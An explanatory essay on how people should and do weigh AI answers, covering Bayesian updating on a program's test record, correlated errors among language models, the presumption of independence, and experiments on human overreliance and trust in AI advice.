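An accurate program answers a checkable question correctly 95 percent of the time, and a coin flip does so 50 percent of the time. Each right answer therefore multiplies the odds that the program is accurate by 1.9, and each wrong answer divides them by 10. Starting from even odds, ten right answers out of ten raise the odds to 613 to 1, so the doctor should be 99.8 percent sure that the program is accurate. A positive verdict on the claim she gave a 1 percent chance should then raise her belief in it to 15.9 percent, compared with 2.6 percent if she had not tested the program.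 With nine right answers and one wrong, she should be 97 percent sure of the program, and the verdict should raise her belief in the claim to 13 percent.

In the clinic where half the patients have the condition, the ten verdicts alone reduced her trust in the program to 0.05 percent, but biopsies confirming them all would raise it to 99.8 percent. The biopsies would also correct her prior, because she would be very unlikely to find five cases among ten patients if only 1 patient in 100 had the condition. Checking only the program's accuracy would have left her prior uncorrected. Even if she were certain that the program was 95 percent accurate, a positive verdict would raise her belief that a patient had the condition from 1 percent to only 16 percent.

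A program's record of correct answers is useful only if a bad program would have done worse on the same questions. A language model that has memorised the standard textbooks but guesses about difficult cases might answer 95 percent of textbook questions correctly, just as a good diagnostic program would. A doctor could not use that score to judge its guesses. The questions also need to cover enough patients with the condition being diagnosed, since a program that calls everyone healthy is right about 99 patients in 100 when the condition affects 1 percent.

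One doctor may not see enough confirmed cases to do this herself. Merdes and colleagues note that people who use medical tests don't expect to learn from their own experience how reliable the tests are. They rely on the extensive trials that a test must pass before it goes on sale.

### When several AI systems agree

A doctor who cannot test a program might consult a second one. Suppose each program is right 90 percent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If both report that a patient has a condition found in 1 percent of patients, the odds that the patient has it are 81 to 99, a probability of 45 percent. A third positive result from an equally accurate, independent program raises the probability to 88 percent.

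If the second program is a copy of the first and always returns the same verdict, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 8.3 percent. Between these extremes, the value of the second opinion depends on how often the second program is wrong when the first is wrong. Call that chance *c*, and assume that it is the same for patients with and without the condition. Both programs are wrong about a fraction 0.1*c* of patients, and both are right about 0.8 + 0.1*c*. The likelihood ratio for two positive verdicts is therefore

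(0.8 + 0.1*c*) ÷ 0.1*c* = 1 + 8/*c*.

The ratio is 81 for independent programs (*c* = 0.1) and 9 for perfect copies (*c* = 1). If the second program is wrong half the times that the first is, the ratio is 17, and two positive verdicts raise the doctor's estimate to only 15 percent.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. But every run uses the same weights, learned from the same training data, so a mistake that comes from the weights may recur on every run. Ten identical answers show that the model's answer is stable, but they are much weaker evidence that it is correct than ten matching answers from independent experts. If the runs contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

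Checking an answer with models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Consulting the two most accurate models may therefore not provide a good second opinion.

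These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the value of *c*, but they show that two models can easily agree on a false answer. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marked another's work, it gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error by about 15 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53 percent if the correlation is 0.2. Some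 of the correlation may come from the events rather than the models, since an unexpected outcome produces a large error in every forecast that gave it a low probability.

In tests of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the vote included weaker models and only someone who knew the right answers could identify the best one. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and the majority often chose a different answer.

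### Treating the possibilities as equally likely

All these calculations start from a prior. The doctor's was 1 percent, but people without such a figure need a default. They might treat every possibility as equally likely, look up how often similar claims have been true, or combine the chances of separate facts as though the facts were unrelated.

Treating possibilities as equally likely works well for dice, because the faces are alike in every way that matters, but elsewhere the result can depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose an AI names one of 20 candidate genes as the cause of a rare disease and gives no reason. A geneticist might reason that the gene either causes the disease or doesn't, and start at 50 percent. Or she might give each of the 20 genes an equal chance and start at 5 percent. If the AI is nine times as likely to name this gene when it is the cause as when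 it is not, she ends up at 90 percent from the first starting point and 32 percent from the second, even though the AI's answer and her knowledge of the gene are the same.

In this example, the list of 20 is the better choice, because the same argument would give every other gene a 50 percent chance too, and they cannot all be the cause. The choice is harder with measurements. A surgeon who knows only that a round tumour is less than 2 centimetres across might treat every diameter as equally likely, which gives a 50 percent chance that it is under 1 centimetre. If she treats every volume as equally likely instead, the chance is 12.5 percent, because halving the diameter divides the volume by eight.

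Christiano and colleagues show that giving a 50 percent chance to every claim that nobody can prove or disprove can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a person knows nothing about two claims, A and B. Under this rule, "both are true", "only A is true", "only B is true" and "neither is true" each get 50 percent. Exactly one of these must be the case, so their chances should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 200 percent. The person can avoid the contradiction by giving A and B a 50 percent chance each and assuming that they are unrelated, which gives each of the four combinations 25 percent.

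### Counting similar cases

A frequency is usually a better starting point, if someone has counted. But every case belongs to many groups, and their frequencies can be very different. When Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, people who grouped it with earlier claimed proofs of the hypothesis, which are almost always wrong, had good reason to dismiss it. People who grouped it with theorems that Lean had accepted, and whose statements experts had checked, had good reason to believe it, but hardly any of those theorems settled famous problems, so it was difficult to say how often theorems in that group turned out to be false.

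Someone in that position could start with the poor record of claimed proofs and then treat Lean's acceptance as strong evidence for this one, or they could start with the good record of theorems that Lean has accepted. They shouldn't do both, because that would count Lean's acceptance twice.

A doctor faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose 1 percent of all patients have a condition, but 3 of the 40 patients with a family history of it do. If her patient has a family history, the smaller group is more relevant and gives a prior of 7.5 percent. A positive verdict from a program that is right 90 percent of the time would raise that to 42 percent, whereas starting from 1 percent it would give only 8.3 percent. But with only 40 patients in the group, chance could easily have produced 1 case or 6 instead of 3.

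Statisticians often deal with this by combining the groups. The doctor might count the overall rate as 100 patients, 1 of whom had the condition, and add the 40 real patients, 3 of whom had it. That gives her 4 cases in 140, or a prior of 2.9 percent, which a positive verdict raises to 21 percent. The figure of 100 is a judgement, but she can test it by checking which number would have best predicted the outcomes of earlier patients.

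### Presuming that two things are unrelated

Sometimes people know how likely two things are separately but not how likely they are together. Christiano and colleagues, who work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), recommend presuming the two are independent and multiplying their probabilities until somebody finds a connection. They call this the presumption of independence and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form in 2012.

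Their main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody had proved that there are infinitely many. Near one million, a randomly chosen number has a chance of about 1 in 13.8 of being prime, or 7.24 percent. The 13.8 is the natural logarithm of one million. If *x* and *x* + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be

7.24% × 7.24% = 0.52%.

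But the divisors of *x* affect which divisors *x* + 2 can have. If *x* is odd, so is *x* + 2, so both are odd half the time. Two unrelated numbers are both odd only a quarter of the time, so this doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 4/9. For *x* and *x* + 2 it is only 1/3, because *x* has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. This multiplies the estimate by 1/3 ÷ 4/9, or 3/4.

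For any prime *p* larger than 2, the same reasoning gives a factor of

(1 − 2/*p*) ÷ (1 − 1/*p*)².

The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it gets closer to 1 as the primes get larger. Multiplying all the factors, including the 2, gives about 1.32, which raises the estimate from 0.52 to 0.69 percent. We should therefore expect about 69 twin pairs among 10,000 numbers near one million, rather than 52. Christiano and colleagues say the corrected estimate appears to agree with counts of actual twin primes.

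The first guess was wrong by about a quarter, which is often good enough. The same method can also be completely wrong. For *x* and *x* + 1 near one million, multiplying the chances that each is prime gives a 0.52 percent chance that both are, but the true chance is zero because one of them is always even.

### How the presumption has fared on harder problems

According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If sums of two *n*th powers were unrelated to *n*th powers, the probability of a solution for *n* = 4 would be 2.8 percent, and solutions for larger *n* would be even less likely. But for *n* = 3, this presumption of independence implies infinitely many solutions with a probability of 100 percent, though only about three among numbers up to a million.

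There are no small solutions. That alone is weak evidence against the presumption, because the chance of finding none by bad luck is about 5 percent. Stronger evidence comes from a formula that turns any solution for *n* = 3 into a larger one. Mathematicians showed that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so there are no solutions at all, and the estimate had to drop from 100 percent to 0.

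On another occasion, the presumption was right and a great mathematician was wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fourth power is the sum of three others. Presuming independence suggests that there should be infinitely many examples, very thinly spread. In 1988 Noam Elkies found one, and Roger Frye then found the smallest:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in such estimates. One is chance, since a particular stretch of 10,000 numbers may contain 60 or 80 twin pairs even if the 0.69 percent is correct. The other is the possibility that somebody will discover a connection that changes the estimate. The 100 percent for Fermat's equation accounted only for chance. Anyone using the presumption to decide what to believe should therefore move the answer away from 0 or 100 percent, and move it further if few people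 have looked for a connection.

The presumption has an advantage over an even split, because people can see what would prove it wrong. A number theorist can look for divisors that *x* and *x* + 2 must share or avoid, while the geneticist has no obvious way to check whether she divided the possibilities correctly. The presumption still cannot replace the other defaults entirely, because someone has to supply the separate probabilities first. The 7.24 percent, for example, came from a theorem about how common primes are. The presumption is also dangerous for the doctor with two programs. Multiplying the programs' likelihood ratios presumes that their errors are unrelated, and there is plenty of evidence that AI systems share mistakes.

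### Later work on the presumption

Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn the presumption into an exact procedure that would take any set of arguments and return a best guess. They listed six properties it should have and knew of no procedure with all six. Their best attempt tracks how quantities vary together and treats any connection it has not calculated as zero. It sometimes gives a negative estimate for a squared number, even though a square cannot be negative.

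They also went through some of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without an exact procedure nobody could measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

Later researchers have asked whether every striking pattern in mathematics has a reason that such an argument could capture. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) connects the project to the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a limited version of the principle into a precise conjecture. One of its examples is Chebyshev's bias, in which primes that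 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for this bias, but when ARC wrote about it, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann Hypothesis.

The method that produced negative squares has since proved useful for neural networks. Engineers usually estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to calculate the estimate from the network's weights, layer by layer, which takes less computation to reach the same accuracy. The networks in the study were untrained and had random weights, so it is not yet known whether the method can do as well on a trained network, such as one that classifies moles.

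## What people assume when no explanation is given

Few people work out a prior before they read an AI's answer, but they still bring assumptions to it. Psychologists and economists identify these assumptions by asking people to predict what an AI will say or how often it will be right, then comparing the predictions with what the AI did.

### Expecting an AI to see what people see

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that people who know nothing about an AI expect it to make the same judgments they would, a tendency called belief projection. They tested this with 89 photographs. For each one, participants had to say which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. One label was correct. The other was the label the AI had wrongly chosen or, if it had chosen correctly, one it easily confused with the correct label.

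The researchers deliberately included many photographs that the AI had misclassified, 59 of the 89 in total. A group of 41 people who saw no explanation expected the AI to choose the correct label on 73 percent of trials, although it had done so for only 34 percent of the photographs. Another group of 46 people saw the same photographs with saliency maps showing what had influenced the AI. The table shows how often each group predicted the AI's answer, using the averages from Yang and colleagues' statistical analysis.

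| | No explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| AI was right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |
| All 89 photographs | 51% | 59% |

People without an explanation did about as well as chance. The maps helped people notice the AI's mistakes, though people still missed more than half of them. The maps may also have made predictions slightly worse when the AI was right. The overall gain depended on the AI being wrong so often. If it had been right about 95 photographs in 100, the same rates would have given 83 percent correct predictions without the maps and 81 percent with them.

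### A model of how people read a saliency map

Yang and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict how a map would change people's minds. The prior for each photograph was the share of the no-explanation group who chose each label. To estimate the likelihoods, they asked other people to outline the parts of the photograph that mattered for each label. They then measured the similarity, *s*, between the AI's map and the average outline, on a scale from 0 to 1. The likelihood of a label is proportional to

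*e*^(−λ(1 − *s*)),

where λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the map and the outline become less alike. It was the only number they had to fit to the data.

People shown a map ask themselves which answer they would have defended by pointing to the parts of the picture it highlights. For one photograph, the two labels were "quill" and "toaster". Suppose 30 percent of people without a map expect the AI to say "quill", and the map has a similarity of 0.8 to the outline for "quill" and 0.3 to the one for "toaster". If λ is 4, the likelihood ratio is *e*^(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. The odds of "quill" then rise from 3:7 to about 22:7, a probability of 76 percent.

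The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Much of that correlation may come from the prior, which the researchers measured by asking similar people about the same photographs. A version that used only the prior did significantly worse, so the maps also influenced people, roughly as the model describes.

It is less certain that the 73 percent shows projection. People find it easy to label photographs, so someone who thinks "the AI will agree with me" and someone who thinks "the AI is usually right" will make the same prediction. The experiment also used only one kind of explanation and a classifier from 2016 that could not generate text. Experiments with language models have since separated the two assumptions more clearly.

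### Projection onto language models

In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict which mathematics problems ChatGPT would solve. ChatGPT's success on these problems had no correlation with how hard people found them, but participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to make their predictions. An assumption that AI is usually right would not make them expect more failures on the problems that people find hard.

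In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made economic decisions for themselves and predicted what a generative AI would choose. Their predictions tended to follow their own choices, which the paper calls self-projection. Faith in the AI's accuracy cannot explain this, because questions of preference, such as how much risk to take, have no correct answer.

Projection, or assuming that others find the same things easy as we do, is a sensible starting point with other people, who mostly share our eyesight, schooling and common sense. It misleads people about AI when different things are easy for a machine. For instance, a doctor who thinks a mole is obviously harmless may assume it was an easy case for the program too, and not think to check the program's answer.

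### Presuming honesty

The deception researcher Timothy Levine argued in his truth-default theory (2014) that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and often don't even consider that someone might be lying. In many of his experiments, an accomplice tempts players in a trivia game to look at the answers while the experimenter is out of the room. An interviewer later asks the players whether they cheated, and other people watch recordings of the interviews and judge who is telling the truth.

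Most people are bad at telling lies from true statements. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 judges, who recognised 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies. Levine thinks leaning towards belief is still reasonable, because most statements are honest. In a survey of 1,000 American adults by Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), about 60 percent said they had told no lies in the previous day. If nine statements in ten are true, a judge with the success rates Bond and DePaulo found will be right about 60 percent of the time, while someone who believes everything will be right 90 percent of the time.

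These experiments involved human speakers, so it is an extrapolation to say that people give machines the same benefit of the doubt. Even a reader who rules out lying does not know whether an AI's answer is right, because the usual problem with AI is that a language model can write something false without anyone intending to deceive.

### Giving one's own opinion more weight

Believing that an adviser is honest does not mean taking the advice. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) asked people to estimate when historical events took place, showed them another person's estimates, and let them revise their own. Participants gave more weight to their own opinions than to the adviser's. Researchers usually measure this as

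weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses 1850, is advised 1890 and settles on 1862, the weight of advice is 12 ÷ 40, or 30 percent. In experiments of this kind, people typically move about a third of the way towards the advice. They would usually do better to move halfway if the adviser is as accurate as they are.

Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's. Users of an AI that gives no reasons are in the same position. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that bad advice damaged an adviser's reputation faster than good advice built it.

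Discounting advice does little harm when the adviser is about as accurate as the person advised, but it does much more when the adviser is a far more accurate machine. Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 9 years and the adviser's errors are independent of hers. If the adviser is also typically off by 9 years, moving 30 percent of the way toward the advice leaves her typically off by 6.9 years, compared with 6.4 if she moved halfway. If the adviser is typically off by only 3 years, moving 30 percent of the way still leaves her typically off by 6.4 years, compared with 3 if she copied the advice.

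### Before and after an algorithm makes a mistake

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well MBA students would do from their applications. A statistical model made better predictions than the participants did. Some participants first watched the model make practice predictions and saw how far off each prediction was. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of the model's predictions or their own.

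About two-thirds of the people who had not seen the model's practice predictions chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Even people who had seen the model beat human forecasters were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, about 200 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was the same number for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45 percent of the way from their first guess toward the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent when they were told it came from people.

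What the participants had seen explains most of the conflict between Logg's and Dietvorst's results. Logg's participants received advice without learning how accurate it was. Dietvorst's participants who lacked this information also tended to favour the algorithm. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they watch one make mistakes, even if a person would have made worse ones.

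Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for an algorithm's estimate weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Even in the photograph experiment, participants moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's number, so they favoured it only relative to other people's estimates.

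People may react harshly to an AI's mistakes partly because they project human abilities onto it. Harvard's graduate school describes experiments in which Raux used ChatGPT and Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. People reacted very strongly when a chatbot failed at something easy or misunderstood a question in a way no person would. An AI can have a very high success rate and still sometimes fail at easy tasks, whereas a human adviser who fails an easy problem is probably bad at hard ones.

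### Judging a language model by a few answers

Most users of a language model never see its full record, so they try a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they did not. People also overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own.

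Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people using one of a language model's answers to guess whether it would get another question right, across 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimates. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, has little bearing on whether a model can do arithmetic.

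Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's estimates. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey to predict when people would revise their estimates. Over 10,000 random pairs of questions, it predicted an average chance of revision of 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. People are unlikely to expect more of a model in chemistry because it got a basic question about colour right, but they are more likely to revise their estimate if it got the question wrong.

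These inferences would work well for a human student, but they worked less well for Llama-2, an older model from Meta. It correctly tracked the positions of three football players who swapped places, and people who saw this became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question about the same players, which it got wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

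A more capable model can be less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Someone who understands the first model's limits will ask it only arithmetic questions, and if they ask 100, all the answers will be right. Someone who assumes the second model can do all mathematics might ask it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and a third of the answers will be wrong. The second model gives twice as many correct answers, but the user does not know which ones they are.

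To see whether this happens with real systems, the researchers compared eight models with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. They used a score that can penalise misplaced confidence more or less heavily. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When the score was weighted for a user who wants to be 99 percent sure before using an answer, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

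Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, but the scores support only the narrower claim that people were about equally bad at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes and Alpaca's. At the 99 percent setting, a score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the calculation adjusts for their number. The two scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 slightly more than a 60 percent chance of correctly answering the questions it missed, and Alpaca only a percentage point or two less. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, so its users might well have had fewer unpleasant surprises in total.

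People in the survey also saw only one earlier answer at a time, from an unnamed model. People who have used a particular model for months may predict its mistakes better. All eight models are now old.

### How accurate people think language models are

People might do better if they judged each answer as they read it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 Americans. Each participant read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, or trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o. In the first set of experiments, every answer came with the model's ordinary explanation.

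Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, but someone who knew how well these models normally did would also have guessed too high. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so hard questions were more common than usual, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only about half the time.

A second measure avoids this difficulty. It is how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and participants scored 59 or 60 percent for all three models. The probability that each model had internally assigned to its answer ranked the pairs correctly 75 to 78 percent of the time. The models' calculations contained information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations.

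Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better than others at spotting the model's wrong answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

With little else to go on, people judged answers by the length of the explanation. In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also responded to wording such as "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still answered no more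 questions correctly themselves, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while their answers were right 79 percent of the time. The gap grew on harder questions, as it does when people rate their own answers. A user who trusted the stated confidence would therefore be misled most on hard questions, where they most need help.

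*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, models usually scored between 70 and 85 percent, where guessing would score 50. That is better than Steyvers's participants, but it leaves many mistakes that look like good answers. In one example, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5 percent. Even a user who could read a model's confidence perfectly would need another way to check important answers.

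### People who decline an explanation

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would see an explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let people choose whether to see one. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They reviewed pairs of real $10,000 loan requests from unemployed people. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both.

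Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants in Chan's study chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of $0.50 and offered others $1 if a loan was repaid. Those offered the $1 were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. The Harvard summary puts the difference in avoidance at about 10 points when Chan hinted that the explanation might involve race and gender.

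The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for being non-white or female. A participant who learned this had to choose between overriding the AI, at some risk to their bonus, and knowingly going along with it. Participants could follow the AI without facing that choice by not looking at the explanation, which Chan calls willful ignorance.

People paid for repayment had an innocent reason to skip the explanations, but it probably doesn't account for the difference between the two groups. One borrower was rated below 10 percent and the other above 90, so an explanation was unlikely to change which loan was the better bet, and someone who cared only about the bonus had no reason to read it. But Chan also ran a version without race and gender. His plan for the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), shows that he replaced them with whether the borrower's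 phone number was odd or even. In that version, the difference between the groups almost vanished. If people paid for repayment had avoided explanations only because they were useless, they should have avoided these just as much.

Other participants did not excuse ignorance. Chan let them take a small loss to reduce the bonuses of people who had followed a biased recommendation. According to Altiorem, their penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had played a part.

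Participants had a dollar or less at stake, whereas professional loan officers must consider laws, auditors and employers. Those pressures could make loan officers more willing to read an explanation, or more anxious to be able to say they had not seen one.

A second experiment removed the moral conflict and asked people only to predict whether an earlier borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the loan "high risk", possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

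This should have made the explanation more valuable, because it would tell participants whether the gap was the reason for the label. If it was, the AI had probably misread the gap and they could discount the warning. Otherwise, they should take the warning seriously. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose by 23.7 percent only when Chan took them through the reasoning step by step. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a nurse has circled a mole in ink has especially good reason to ask whether the program responded to the ink, but she may feel that she already knows enough.

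## Whether explanations reduce overreliance

More than half of the people in Chan's lending experiment went without an explanation. What they lost depends on whether an explanation would have helped them judge the answer. In several well-known experiments, explanations led people to accept more of an AI's answers, including the wrong ones, although designers hope that readers who see bad reasons will reject the answer. Other experiments have found explanations that help, usually by making a mistake easy to see.

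### How researchers measure reliance

In most experiments on reliance, participants answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this design. If participants see the AI's answer from the start, researchers cannot tell whether it persuaded them or they would have given the same answer anyway.

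When answers lie on a scale, the weight of advice measures how far a person moved, but not whether moving was a good idea. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that account for who was right. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had been wrong and it was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100 percent on both.

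*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used these measures with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80 percent accurate, and arranged for it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures. The AI gave no explanations. The table covers all 5,352 decisions.

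| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |

The dermatologists could have corrected a wrong answer by following the AI's correct advice in 1,384 cases, but they did so in only 139, or 10 percent. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, they kept their own in 487 of 569 cases, or 86 percent. Their accuracy rose from about 64 to 65 percent. Copying the AI every time would have raised it to 79 percent.

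Some researchers count a case as overreliance whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong, regardless of the person's initial answer. By that definition, the dermatologists overrelied in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the AI was wrong (56 percent). But in 543 of those 625 cases, they were already wrong before they saw the advice. In the other 82, they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies used this definition, so two studies that both report overreliance may have measured different things.

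Küper and colleagues also scored the dermatologists' study strictly, counting any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. Some of the "wrong" first answers therefore came from undecided doctors, and a doctor who moved from "probably benign" to the middle after correct advice still counted as wrong. Relative AI reliance may therefore understate how much the advice influenced the doctors. Still, the average weight of advice was only about 10 percent, much less than the third people typically give to human advisers.

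Dermatologists who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its answer, whether it was right or wrong. More experienced dermatologists trusted it less and were less likely to adopt its answer in both cases. Greater trust was therefore not associated with being better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Surveys of trust cannot replace these measurements. In Rehman's *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026), 342 AI users in South Korea each rated a system of their own choice. People who thought their system explained itself well tended to say they understood it, and people who trusted their system tended to say their trust matched its performance. Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, and acknowledges that the answers cannot show whether anyone's reliance was appropriate.

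### How average accuracy can hide overreliance

Even an experiment that measures decisions can miss a rise in overreliance if it reports only the share of correct decisions. In an invented example, a program judges 100 moles, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. A doctor accepts or rejects each verdict, and rejecting a wrong verdict gives the correct answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
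|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 30 of 40 (75%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Correct decisions | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

With explanations, the doctor accepts six more right verdicts and six more wrong ones, so her accuracy stays at 78 percent while her overreliance rises from 25 to 40 percent. Her patients may be worse off if the six new mistakes are missed melanomas and the six she now avoids were unnecessary biopsies, because a missed melanoma does more harm.

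As with Yang's saliency maps, the overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. The explanations in this example raise her acceptance of right verdicts by 10 percentage points and of wrong ones by 15. If the program is right with probability *p*, they improve her accuracy when

10*p* > 15(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 60 percent. With a program that is right 90 percent of the time, the same explanations would raise her accuracy from 79.5 to 87 percent. With one that is right half the time, they would lower it from 77.5 to 75 percent.

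An experimenter can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by changing how often the AI is wrong. Researchers who study overreliance usually include many wrong answers, because they need enough cases to measure how often people accept them. In the dermatologists' study, correct advice raised accuracy by about 3 points and incorrect advice lowered it by about 7. At those rates, the advice would have done more harm than good if the AI had been right less than about 70 percent of the time.

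### The early experiments

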